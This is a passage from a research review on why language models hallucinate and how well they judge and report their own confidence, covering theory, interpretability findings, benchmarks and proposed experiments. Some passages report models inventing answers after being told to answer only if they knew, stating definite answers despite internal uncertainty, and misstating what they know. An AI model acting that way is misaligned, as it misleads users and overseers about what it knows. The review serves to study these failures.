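Someone who has the training data can use an index to find every passage about Varga and count how many give her birthplace. If none do, the data has a gap.

A trained model's weights contain no list of sources and no record of which document caused which change. Each batch of training text changes the weights slightly, and later batches change the same weights again. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a study of where models' knowledge ends, notes that later training can also damage what a model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

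As a result, cases that an audit would separate can look alike in the model's answers.

| Case | What a search of the training data finds | What the model's repeated answers probably look like |
|---|---|---|
| Fact never seen | Nothing | They differ, or agree on a plausible guess |
| Fact seen but not retained | A few passages | They differ, or agree on a plausible guess |
| Falsehood seen often | Many passages | They agree on the falsehood |
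| True fact seen often | Many passages | They agree on the truth |

To a model, a fact missing from its training data looks like one it was trained on but didn't retain. That confusion does little harm, since the model should hedge in both cases. A popular falsehood also looks like a well-known truth, which is worse. Searching the training data for gaps wouldn't catch the falsehood, because the search would find plenty of passages that support it. Someone would have to check whether those passages are true.

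OpenAI gives an example that could fit either of the first two cases. Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. The disagreement between these answers was a usable sign that the model didn't know the date, but it gave one each time instead of declining to answer.

### Facts that appear only once

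Statisticians can estimate how much a body of text leaves out without knowing what the missing facts are. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, the next such statement from the same source has about a 20% chance (200 divided by 1,000) of concerning someone new. The reasoning is that any one of the 1,000 statements can be set aside and treated as the next one. It concerns someone new exactly when that person's birthday appears nowhere else, which is true of 200 of them.

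*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses this estimate to set a minimum on how often base models make things up. OpenAI's 2025 version extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nothing else in the data helps to predict.

The proof by Kalai and colleagues depends on a simple observation. A training algorithm's output can't depend on an answer that the data never gave. One can therefore imagine choosing the missing birthdays at random after training has finished, and whatever date the model then favours has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. With at least 99% probability, the base model's error rate is at least

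s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the data, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. The guaranteed errors are about people whose birthdays are missing from the data. The birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how often questions about missing birthdays will come up.

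This result uses "calibrated" in an unusual sense, to describe a model that produces the answers it rates as likely about as often as the training text contains them. A model that learns to say "I don't know" about every unfamiliar birthday no longer matches the text, so δ grows and the minimum can fall to zero. OpenAI therefore describes hallucinations as inevitable only for base models. A system with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never make anything up. The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper doesn't mean that a model with calibrated hedges must hallucinate.

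Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, drop the calibration condition and show that a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, give some to false statements. More training data alone doesn't solve this. Their result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption fits birthdays better than birthplaces, because a Hungarian surname makes a Hungarian birthplace more likely, so a model can sometimes guess a missing birthplace correctly.

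They also point out that the training data alone can't show how much a model hallucinates, because many different sources could have produced the same data. In this framework a fact is anything the source contains, so a popular falsehood counts as a fact, and the theory doesn't help with the hardest of the cases above.

Whoever holds the training data can calculate s, but the model can't, because it has no counts. It might still be able to tell which birthdays are missing. Kalai and colleagues show that the minimum is nearly exact by constructing an algorithm that memorizes every birthday in the data and spreads its guesses evenly over all 365 dates for everyone else. Anyone who could see the algorithm's probabilities could tell which birthdays it lacked, because it gives every date the same probability for those people. The theorem shows that this algorithm must make errors, but not that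 the errors are hard to recognize.

Real models memorize less neatly than this. They fail to retain some facts from their training data, and when a fact was absent from it, they may favour a plausible answer instead of spreading probability evenly. Experiments are needed to determine whether the missing facts can still be identified.

### Detecting falsehoods from true examples

A second theoretical result concerns whether true statements alone are enough to detect a model's falsehoods. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) imagine a detector that receives an endless list of true statements and can check whether a language model would produce any given statement. After each new item, the detector gives a verdict on whether the model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if its verdict eventually becomes correct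 and stays correct.

"(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models" proves that detecting a model's hallucinations is exactly as hard as language identification, a problem learning theorists have studied since the 1960s. In that problem, a learner sees examples from an unknown set and has to work out which set it is, which is impossible for most collections of possible sets.

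To see why, suppose that either every statement is true or only the first few are, and nobody knows how many. The model under test produces every statement. If the detector's list of true statements repeats only statement 1 for long enough, the detector must eventually conclude that the model hallucinates, since statement 1 may be the only true one. If statement 2 then appears and the list repeats 1 and 2 for long enough, the detector must reach the same conclusion again, and likewise after statements 3 and 4 are added. If the list keeps growing this way forever, every statement is true and the model never hallucinates, but the detector keeps returning to the wrong conclusion.

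Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, in which the true statements are the multiples of some unknown number. That case is easy, because the smallest number on the list identifies the unknown number. The mistake in the illustration doesn't affect their theorem.

Labelled falsehoods make detection possible. If the list contains every possible statement, each marked true or false, the detector only has to check whether the model would produce any of the statements marked false. It will eventually find one if the model hallucinates, and will never find one otherwise.

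Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training on feedback, including RLHF. This fits the evidence on hedging well. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), Kapoor and colleagues' estimators and RLCR all use a model's own answers, marked right or wrong, and true text alone doesn't provide those marks. But the theorem requires correct labels, and RLHF uses people's preferences, which can favour a confident falsehood, so the theorem supports training on checked answers more than training on ratings.

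The result also leaves out much of what matters for a hedge:

- The detector eventually sees a label for every statement, so it never has to generalize. A real training set has thousands of graded answers, and the model has to hedge on questions outside it.
- The verdict covers the whole model. One falsehood among billions of statements counts as hallucination, and every current chatbot would fail that test. A hedge concerns a single answer.
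- The detector must become permanently right, whereas a hedge only has to give a reasonable probability.
- Real pretraining text isn't a list of unmarked truths. It contains falsehoods, and also sentences such as "It is a myth that", which label some of them.

Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications make the negative result stronger, because the real task is messier. Their argument holds for a detector that must never be wrong, but estimating how likely one answer is to be right is a different task and may be easier. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could meet a looser goal, such as telling whether the share of falsehoods exceeds a threshold.

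A broader impossibility claim has less bearing on hedging. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) list all possible models of a given kind and define a "truth" that contradicts each of them on infinitely many inputs. Their definition allows only one correct output per input, so "I don't know" usually counts as a hallucination too. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but reply that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability, so a model could fail on infinitely many questions that almost nobody asks. They prove that enough good training data can make the probability of an error arbitrarily small, and therefore blame hallucinations in practice on the data or the algorithm.

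### Familiar names

Researchers have found a signal inside models that partly indicates what the models know, though it seems to cover names better than facts. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into simpler components. They found directions in that state that indicate whether the model recognizes a person or thing as one it can recall facts about. Changing these directions made the model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it didn't. The researchers trained the autoencoders on the base model, yet the directions also affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that fine-tuning made use of a signal that pretraining had already produced.

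Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declines to answer questions because it lacks information. When a prompt mentions someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" signal suppresses that default and the model answers. The default stays on for an unknown name, such as Michael Batkin. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" signal themselves, the model fairly consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

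The mechanism can also fail without any interference. If Claude recognizes a name but has learned nothing else about the person, the familiar name can still switch off the default. Anthropic found that the model then makes up a plausible answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, for example, it named a famous one that he didn't write.

The name signal is closer to a count of the passages about a person than to a count of the passages that give a particular fact, which is what an audit would produce. The two counts usually rise together, because people discussed in many documents also have more of their details recorded. A hedge based on names fails for an obscure detail about a famous person, when many passages discuss the person but few or none give the detail.

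The frequency of the fact itself should be a better guide. OpenAI notes that large models rarely make mistakes about often-repeated facts, such as Einstein's birthday. Each repetition affects the weights, so together they could leave a trace that a model can use without having stored a count. But frequency measures how often people wrote something, not whether it is true. OpenAI lists errors copied from the training data as a separate cause of hallucination, and adds that later training reduces some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. One would expect this improvement if labelled falsehoods supply information that frequency can't.

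### Signals that a question has no answer

A model can also have a warning signal and answer anyway. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The researchers used answerable questions and three kinds of unanswerable ones: questions with no known answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which they had removed.

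Researchers compared the scores each model gave, just before replying, to the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of an abstention. The difference between the two scores correctly predicted in 97.6% of cases whether the model would answer. It also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but on 27% of the unanswerable questions the difference still favoured answering.

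The researchers traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. The components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and often fail to reverse the effect. Strengthening the abstaining components mostly replaced one error with another. It cut answers to unanswerable questions by about a third but raised abstentions on answerable questions from 32% to about 42%.

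A small classifier that read the components separately raised the accuracy of the decision by 12.2 points, to 81.4%, and reduced needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. The models' internal states therefore contained more information about answerability than the models used.

Nguyen and colleagues present this as a failure of control rather than knowledge. Their evidence supports that for unanswerable questions, but they didn't study wrong answers to answerable ones. A model can recognize an unanswerable question without detecting a gap in its training data, either because the passage it was given lacks the answer or because it has learned from ordinary text that nobody knows the answer. But a question about Varga's birthplace would have an answer, and nothing in the question shows that the documents left it out.

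### Knowledge cutoffs as a test

Models' statements about recent events come closer to a test for coverage gaps, because everything after a model's knowledge cutoff should be missing from its training data. Developers usually publish a cutoff date, but it is approximate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the date may cover only pretraining, while data collected later adds some newer information. *LLMLagBench* found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly from different stages of training. A model may also give a cutoff that is too early and still invent events from long after its training ended.

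*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared what models knew with what they claimed to know, using 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation figures, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. In one prompt, the model had to choose the right value from three or four options. In another, it also had to choose between "I know this value" and "I do not know this value". To measure accuracy, the researchers dropped the figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. That left 1,340 facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

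| Model | Right answers | Claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it denies knowing | Difference within the same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% | 18 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% | 8 points |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% | 39 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% | 28 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% | 6 points |

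Qian and colleagues conclude that most of the larger models know more than they admit. The comparison of 76% with 38% for GPT-5 exaggerates this a little, because only the 76% figure leaves out the easy facts, and lucky guesses count as right answers. If GPT-5 guessed at random whenever it didn't know, a score of 76% would mean that it knew about 67%. GPT-5 may also have half-remembered some figures, in which case "I do not know", followed by a good guess, is a fair description of what it knew.

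GPT-5 denied knowing facts from both before and after its measured knowledge ended, in the third quarter of 2024. Yet it got 75% of the earlier ones right and 33% of the later ones. It could have expressed that difference by giving a probability instead of only saying whether it knew.

The last column of the table compares facts from the same period, so a model can't do well on it just by noticing the date. For GPT-5, the difference between facts it claimed to know and facts it denied knowing falls from 34 points to 18, so the period accounts for roughly half of the original difference. The rest could reflect individual facts or types of fact. For example, GPT-5 claimed to know only 5% of the share prices, although it got 59% of them right.

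Llama-3.3-70B may have seen facts in training that it didn't retain. Its accuracy fell to chance on figures from after the second quarter of 2021, but it claimed to know figures up to the first quarter of 2023. Its developer gives December 2023 as the training cutoff. If that date is right, the training data covered the later period, and the model's claims matched the dates of the documents more closely than they matched what it could recall. The data may instead have contained few of these particular figures, but Qian and colleagues couldn't search it to check.

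The exact dates depend on how far accuracy has to fall before the researchers count the knowledge as gone. With a more lenient rule, Llama's claims still ended six or seven quarters after its knowledge did, but the delay for GPT-4o rose from one quarter to six.

The wording of the prompt also changed the claims. When asked for a prediction, GPT-5 claimed prior knowledge of 39% of the outcomes. When it was told to answer as if the date were just before the outcome, that share fell to 1%, while its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. The instruction arguably invites role-play, so this isn't quite a false report, but it shows that such statements can change while the knowledge stays the same. The models weren't specially trained to report what they knew, so the results don't show what such training could achieve.

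### Hedging without a list of gaps

A model can give calibrated hedges without meeting the standard in the audit argument, because it only has to estimate the chance that its answer is right. Suppose a model's sampled answers disagree with each other on 1,000 questions, and graded examples show that it gets 30% of such questions right. It can state 30% confidence without distinguishing facts its training data lacked from facts it failed to retain. If new questions contain a similar mix of the two, the hedges will be calibrated.

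Popular falsehoods are harder to detect. Suppose that on each of another 1,000 questions the model's samples all agree, and that 950 of the answers are true while 50 are falsehoods the model saw often in training. Stating 95% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a reader find the 50 false ones. Graded examples can improve on this only if something else separates the two groups, such as the kind of document that repeats the falsehoods. The argument from missing records therefore does little to undermine calibration, but it is more of a problem for discrimination, mainly for errors the model makes consistently.

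Others can also audit the training data on the model's behalf, using a corpus-search tool that indexes the documents and returns the passages that match a query, along with a count. Anyone can build such a tool for a model with public training data, such as OLMo, and developers of commercial models could build one for their own use. Software could run the search after each answer and add a warning when no passage supports the answer. Developers could also use the counts to choose which training examples should contain hedges.

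Such a tool has limits. A search for "Varga" and "Pécs" misses a passage that calls Varga "the botanist" and Pécs "her father's parish". A passage that the search does find may have left no usable trace in the model, as perhaps happened with Llama's economic figures. Many matching passages may also repeat the same mistake. Asking the model the same question several times would help with lost facts, and checking answers against reliable sources would help with falsehoods. A developer who wants to catch these errors as well as gaps in the data needs both checks in addition to the search.

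### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could control what goes into pretraining to test directly whether models detect their own gaps. They would invent several thousand people and write documents about them. Some names would appear hundreds of times and others only a few times. Each person's birthplace would appear never, once, or many times, independently of how often the name appeared. For some people, the documents would repeat a false birthplace that differs from the one in the answer key.

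The researchers would then pretrain two models with the same design. Every name would appear equally often in both models' data, but each model's data would include the birthplaces missing from the other's. They would train both models to hedge, using graded answers about half of the people, and then ask about the rest. If the two models hedge on the same people, their hedges depend on the names or the questions. If each hedges on the people whose birthplaces its own data lacked, including those with familiar names, the models can detect at least some of their gaps. Kadavath and colleagues ran a rough version of this test by comparing two models with different pretraining data. They found only a small effect, but they couldn't control which facts each model's data contained.

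If nothing in the data distinguishes the false birthplaces from true ones, the argument about missing birthdays applies again. The model's output can't depend on the truth, so training on graded answers about other people couldn't teach it to hedge specifically on the false ones. The researchers should therefore put some of the false birthplaces only in documents of a recognizable kind, such as gossip columns. A model that learned to hedge on those would be using evidence about its sources, even though it has no list of them.

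## Whether trained confidence holds on unfamiliar subjects

Developers can't grade a model's answers on every subject its users will ask about, so trained confidence has to work outside the training set. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) did so only partly, since training on trivia gave poor estimates on story completion. Confidence carries over better when the model has learned to measure how strongly it favours one answer, which it can do on any topic, than when it has learned how often it is right on particular topics.

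### Accuracy on nearby topics, consistency on distant ones

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) found evidence of both. They trained ten open models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion weights, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The target for each question was the probability the original model gave the correct option. The training adjusted a small set of added weights and a probe that turned the model's internal state into a number from 0 to 1.

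The questions came from university-level exams, medical exams and computer-generated arithmetic problems. The researchers kept whole topics out of training and used them for testing. The medical test questions were about eyes, skin and physiology, and the university-level ones were about computer science, history and philosophy. The arithmetic test topic, multiplication by a one-digit number, was much closer to its training topics, which included harder multiplication and one-digit addition.

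On the test topics, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after it. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of training, because confidence came from a percentage the model wrote before training and from the probe afterward. A probe trained on the unchanged model would have been a fairer baseline.

To find out what the trained confidence was following, the researchers compared it with output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's answers are:

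consistency = 1 − H / ln M, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here M is the number of options and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to option i. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it gives one option a probability of 1, whether or not that option is right.

| Qwen3.5-9B tested on | Correlation of confidence with accuracy | Correlation of confidence with consistency |
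|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The other models mostly showed the same pattern. On the medical questions, Qwen was highly confident where it reliably chose the right option, but also on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong one. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, even though its true accuracy was often close to zero.

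Yax and colleagues also tested every model on the datasets it had not trained on, because arithmetic might be easier to judge. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on the exam and medical questions. When they were trained on exam or medical questions, it followed consistency everywhere, including on arithmetic. Whether confidence followed accuracy therefore depended on how similar the test questions were to the training set. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence shifted steadily from accuracy towards consistency as this similarity fell, though some of the trend may come from arithmetic problems all looking alike.

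### A confident error, worked through

Suppose a model puts 90% on a wrong option, 4% on the right one and 3% on each of the other two. Its accuracy on this question is 0.04. The entropy H of these probabilities is about 0.43, so the model's consistency is 1 − H/ln 4, or about 0.69. Its consistency would be the same if the 90% were on the right option and the 4% on the wrong one. Confidence that follows consistency would also be the same in both cases, so a reader can't use it to detect the error.

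As with popular falsehoods, such confidence can still be calibrated, but it may not stay calibrated when the subject changes. If the 90% is on the right option in 75 of 100 such questions, average accuracy is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.04, or about 0.69, the same as the consistency. On a harder subject, where the 90% is on the right option only half the time, average accuracy drops to 0.47, and a model that still states 0.69 is overconfident.

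Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may have no internal signal that a firmly held belief is false, as Yona and colleagues conjectured. But their results also count against the most sceptical view of learned hedges, that a model learns only which topics are hard. Such a model could not track how much its answers to each question vary on topics it never trained on, as the trained model did.

A link between a model's confidence and the consistency of its answers doesn't show that the model has privileged access to its own state. Many models tend to give more varied answers to hard questions, so another model's consistency might have predicted the confidence nearly as well. The researchers didn't test this.

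In two further experiments, the models learned to follow consistency early in training. On the exam and medical questions, they later learned to predict their accuracy almost perfectly, but only for the questions used in training. Longer training therefore mostly taught them their record on those questions.

Consistency may be easy to read at the end of the network, where the internal state directly determines the answer probabilities, so in the other experiment the researchers retrained the models with the probe halfway through. The average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but confidence still followed consistency. Most of the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic disappeared.

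### From one subject or task to another

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested transfer in larger models that write out their own confidence. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on exam questions, school mathematics and trivia. For each question they sampled ten answers, counted how many matched the most common one, and looked up how often the model was right at that level of agreement. They used that accuracy, plus a little random noise, as the confidence label.

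The lookup matters because agreement overstates accuracy. On the exam questions, for example, answers with eight-in-ten agreement might be correct only 35% of the time. Using raw agreement as the label left discrimination about the same but raised ECE by 0.27. The ranking of answers thus came from agreement, while the right level of confidence depended on the model's record with that kind of question.

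Testing a model's confidence on one subject can give a misleading picture of its reliability on another. When GPT-4.1-mini was trained and tested on the same kind of questions, its AUROC rose by 0.17 on average and its ECE fell by 0.57. On three new datasets, AUROC rose by only 0.05 and ECE fell by only 0.03. The table gives AUROC and then ECE for each.

| What the model practised | Common misconceptions | Medicine | Law |
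|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.71 / 0.23 | 0.58 / 0.33 |
| Stating confidence | 0.73 / 0.18 | 0.75 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.20 |
| Comparing two questions | 0.63 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.27 | 0.58 / 0.27 |
| Both tasks | 0.76 / 0.13 | 0.79 / 0.15 | 0.66 / 0.15 |

Training the model to state its confidence improved discrimination on the misconception questions but worsened calibration. One would expect this if the model still based its confidence on agreement, but the same level of agreement corresponded to a different accuracy on these new questions.

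In the comparison task, the model sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. Training on this task didn't improve the model's stated confidence, nor did training it to state confidence improve its comparisons. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines. If training simply gave the model access to a signal it already had, training on either task should have improved both. Training may instead have connected the signal to one form of output, which would fit Guo and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning mainly changed the confidence digit.

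Training on both stating confidence and comparing it gave GPT-4.1-mini the best discrimination on all three new datasets. It also improved Llama's stated confidence, but Llama's comparisons were worse than after training on comparison alone. A developer who wants a model to hedge in ordinary conversation should probably include hedges in the training, because a model trained to give a percentage on request may not hedge unprompted.

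### Other languages

Existing models are also less well calibrated in some languages than in others. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 versions of open models on the same 1,000 exam questions in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. Average calibration error was lowest in English, and the difference was significant for every language except French. The models were also more accurate in English, but language still predicted calibration error after the researchers controlled for accuracy, most clearly when the models expressed their confidence in words.

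A second difficulty is that readers do not always agree on how much confidence a hedged answer expresses. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers to give the lowest and highest confidence that each of 80 hedged answers in their language might express. The average range was 47% to 69% in Italian and 34% to 60% in Japanese. Some of this difference may come from the answers themselves, because GPT-5 mini wrote them separately in each language, though with the same mix of intended confidence levels. Speakers of the same language also disagreed about some answers. When a Japanese answer combined a strong disclaimer with a tentative choice of B, some annotators thought it expressed almost no confidence and others thought it expressed a moderate amount.

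This study doesn't show whether training in one language carries over to another. Park and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since their training in English also improved yes-or-no self-reports in other languages, but "yes" is easier to translate than a hedge. A direct test would train a model to hedge in English, then score its Japanese hedges using the values that Japanese readers give them.

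### Questions that have no answer

Most confidence training uses questions with known answers, so questions without one are unfamiliar in a different way. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 of them from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. The researchers counted any response that avoided a definite answer as an abstention, including one that only expressed uncertainty, so their results also cover some hedging.

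Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models that developers had built them from. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where their training had made them more accurate.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of open models with a published version from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences mostly increased appropriate abstention, except on questions with missing context. RLVR, which gives no credit for abstaining, then reduced it.

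The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their working but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that such models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar failure to act on an internal signal.

The models in AbstentionBench are now old, and newer work suggests that their behaviour is easy to change. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that one example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding efficient reasoning also improves abstention.

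In mathematics, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, rewarded models with 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a value c in between for abstaining. With standard algorithms, this reward sometimes produced a model that always abstained. Once nearly every sample is an abstention, the model has few right answers to learn from and the training signal almost vanishes. The researchers therefore maximized a different quantity:

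(1 − c) ln P(right) + c ln(1 − P(wrong))

The first term falls without limit as right answers become rare, so the training keeps pushing the model to solve the problem. On AIME problems, their most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered right answers by only 3.1 points. The less cautious model therefore got at most 20.9% right and the cautious one at most 17.8%, so no more than about two thirds of the answers the cautious model still gave were correct. Both the training and this test used mathematics, so the result shows transfer to new problems but not to a new subject.

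A model that abstains more isn't necessarily better at choosing when to abstain. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. When the researchers replaced the right answer with another wrong one, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average. The rise was statistically significant for two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points).

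Abstention therefore depended much more on the model's general caution than on whether a right answer was available. But many of the questions concern a single finding from one paper. A model that hasn't learned the finding can't detect that it is missing from the options, so abstaining is reasonable whether or not the right answer is listed.

General caution could also explain some apparent gains from training. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) had models invent tasks and judge several times whether each was feasible, rewarding them when their judgements agreed, without using external answers. The models were then tested on 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions from a separate set. The F1 score, which combines how many unanswerable questions a model catches with how often it is right to flag one, rose from 56% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 62% to 68% for Qwen2.5 7B. If F1 treats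 "unanswerable" as the category to detect, a model that flags every question would score 67%, so the F1 score alone can't rule out that the improvement came largely from flagging more questions.

### Longer reasoning

The evidence so far is mixed on whether more time to reason helps a model notice its mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues varied how much one reasoning model could write before answering, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As the limit rose, the model became more accurate, but it abstained on unanswerable questions equally often on one mathematics dataset and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

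Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested how well Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could judge the confidence of climate experts. They took statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, removed the label that gave the experts' confidence, and asked the model to guess it. The model became more overconfident with a larger reasoning budget. The test did not measure the model's confidence in its own answers, and a model could overestimate how sure climate scientists are yet still be well calibrated about its own guesses.

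Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed the label correctly 48.7% of the time without a search tool and 89.3% of the time with one. Lacombe and colleagues interpret this as evidence that access to information matters more than longer reasoning. But the reports print the label right after each statement, so the search may have found the label itself.

Longer reasoning could also raise trained confidence without improving accuracy, if it makes a model's samples agree more often and the confidence follows that agreement. Neither study tested this, and Yax and colleagues had their models answer without reasoning steps.

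### Whether reinforcement learning transfers better

The best results on new subjects come from reinforcement learning. RLCR roughly halved calibration error on datasets not used in training. Liu and colleagues trained for faithful uncertainty on one set of trivia questions, and the training also worked on a wide range of others. These gains look larger than those from Steyvers and colleagues' supervised training, although the models and test questions differ.

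These results don't contradict those of Yax and colleagues, because a model whose confidence depends on how consistent its answers are could produce both. Faithful uncertainty uses agreement among samples as its target, so success there is little evidence that a model can detect errors it makes consistently. RLCR's target is correctness, but on new datasets it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than agreement alone has done in some other studies.

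RLCR might still do better because its model gives a confidence estimate after writing out its reasoning and answer, so the estimate can reflect a contradiction or a failed check. Yax and colleagues' models had to predict their accuracy before answering. The published averages don't show whether this difference helps, because they don't separate errors that vary across a model's samples from errors that it repeats every time.

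### Testing large models on their consistent errors

An experiment on a large reasoning model could separate the two kinds of error. Researchers would train the model to state its confidence on some subjects and hold out others, some closely related to the training subjects and some entirely different. They would also hold out some questions on the trained subjects, which Yax and colleagues did not do for medicine. This would show whether the model needs a familiar topic or nearly identical questions for its confidence to follow its accuracy.

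The researchers would sample 20 answers to each test question before the confidence training and keep the questions on which all 20 agreed. Some of these answers would be right and others wrong, but all would have the same level of agreement, so agreement could not be used to distinguish them. The researchers would then measure the AUROC of the trained model's confidence in these same answers.

If the confidence only follows consistency, the AUROC should be close to 0.5 on distant subjects, even if it is high on the full set of questions. A clearly higher AUROC would mean the model had learned something about its consistent errors that carries over to those subjects. With 10,000 such questions, 500 of them answered wrongly, the margin of error around 0.5 would be about 0.03, small enough to detect an AUROC of 0.55.

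The experiment would need to compare the trained model with its untrained version, with both reporting confidence in the same format to avoid the change of method in Yax and colleagues' before-and-after figures. It would also need a second model of similar ability to judge the same answers. If that model separated right answers from wrong ones just as well, the trained model's confidence would probably reflect general knowledge about which answers are plausible. Running the experiment with both short and long reasoning would show whether extra reasoning exposes consistent errors or only makes the model more confident in them.
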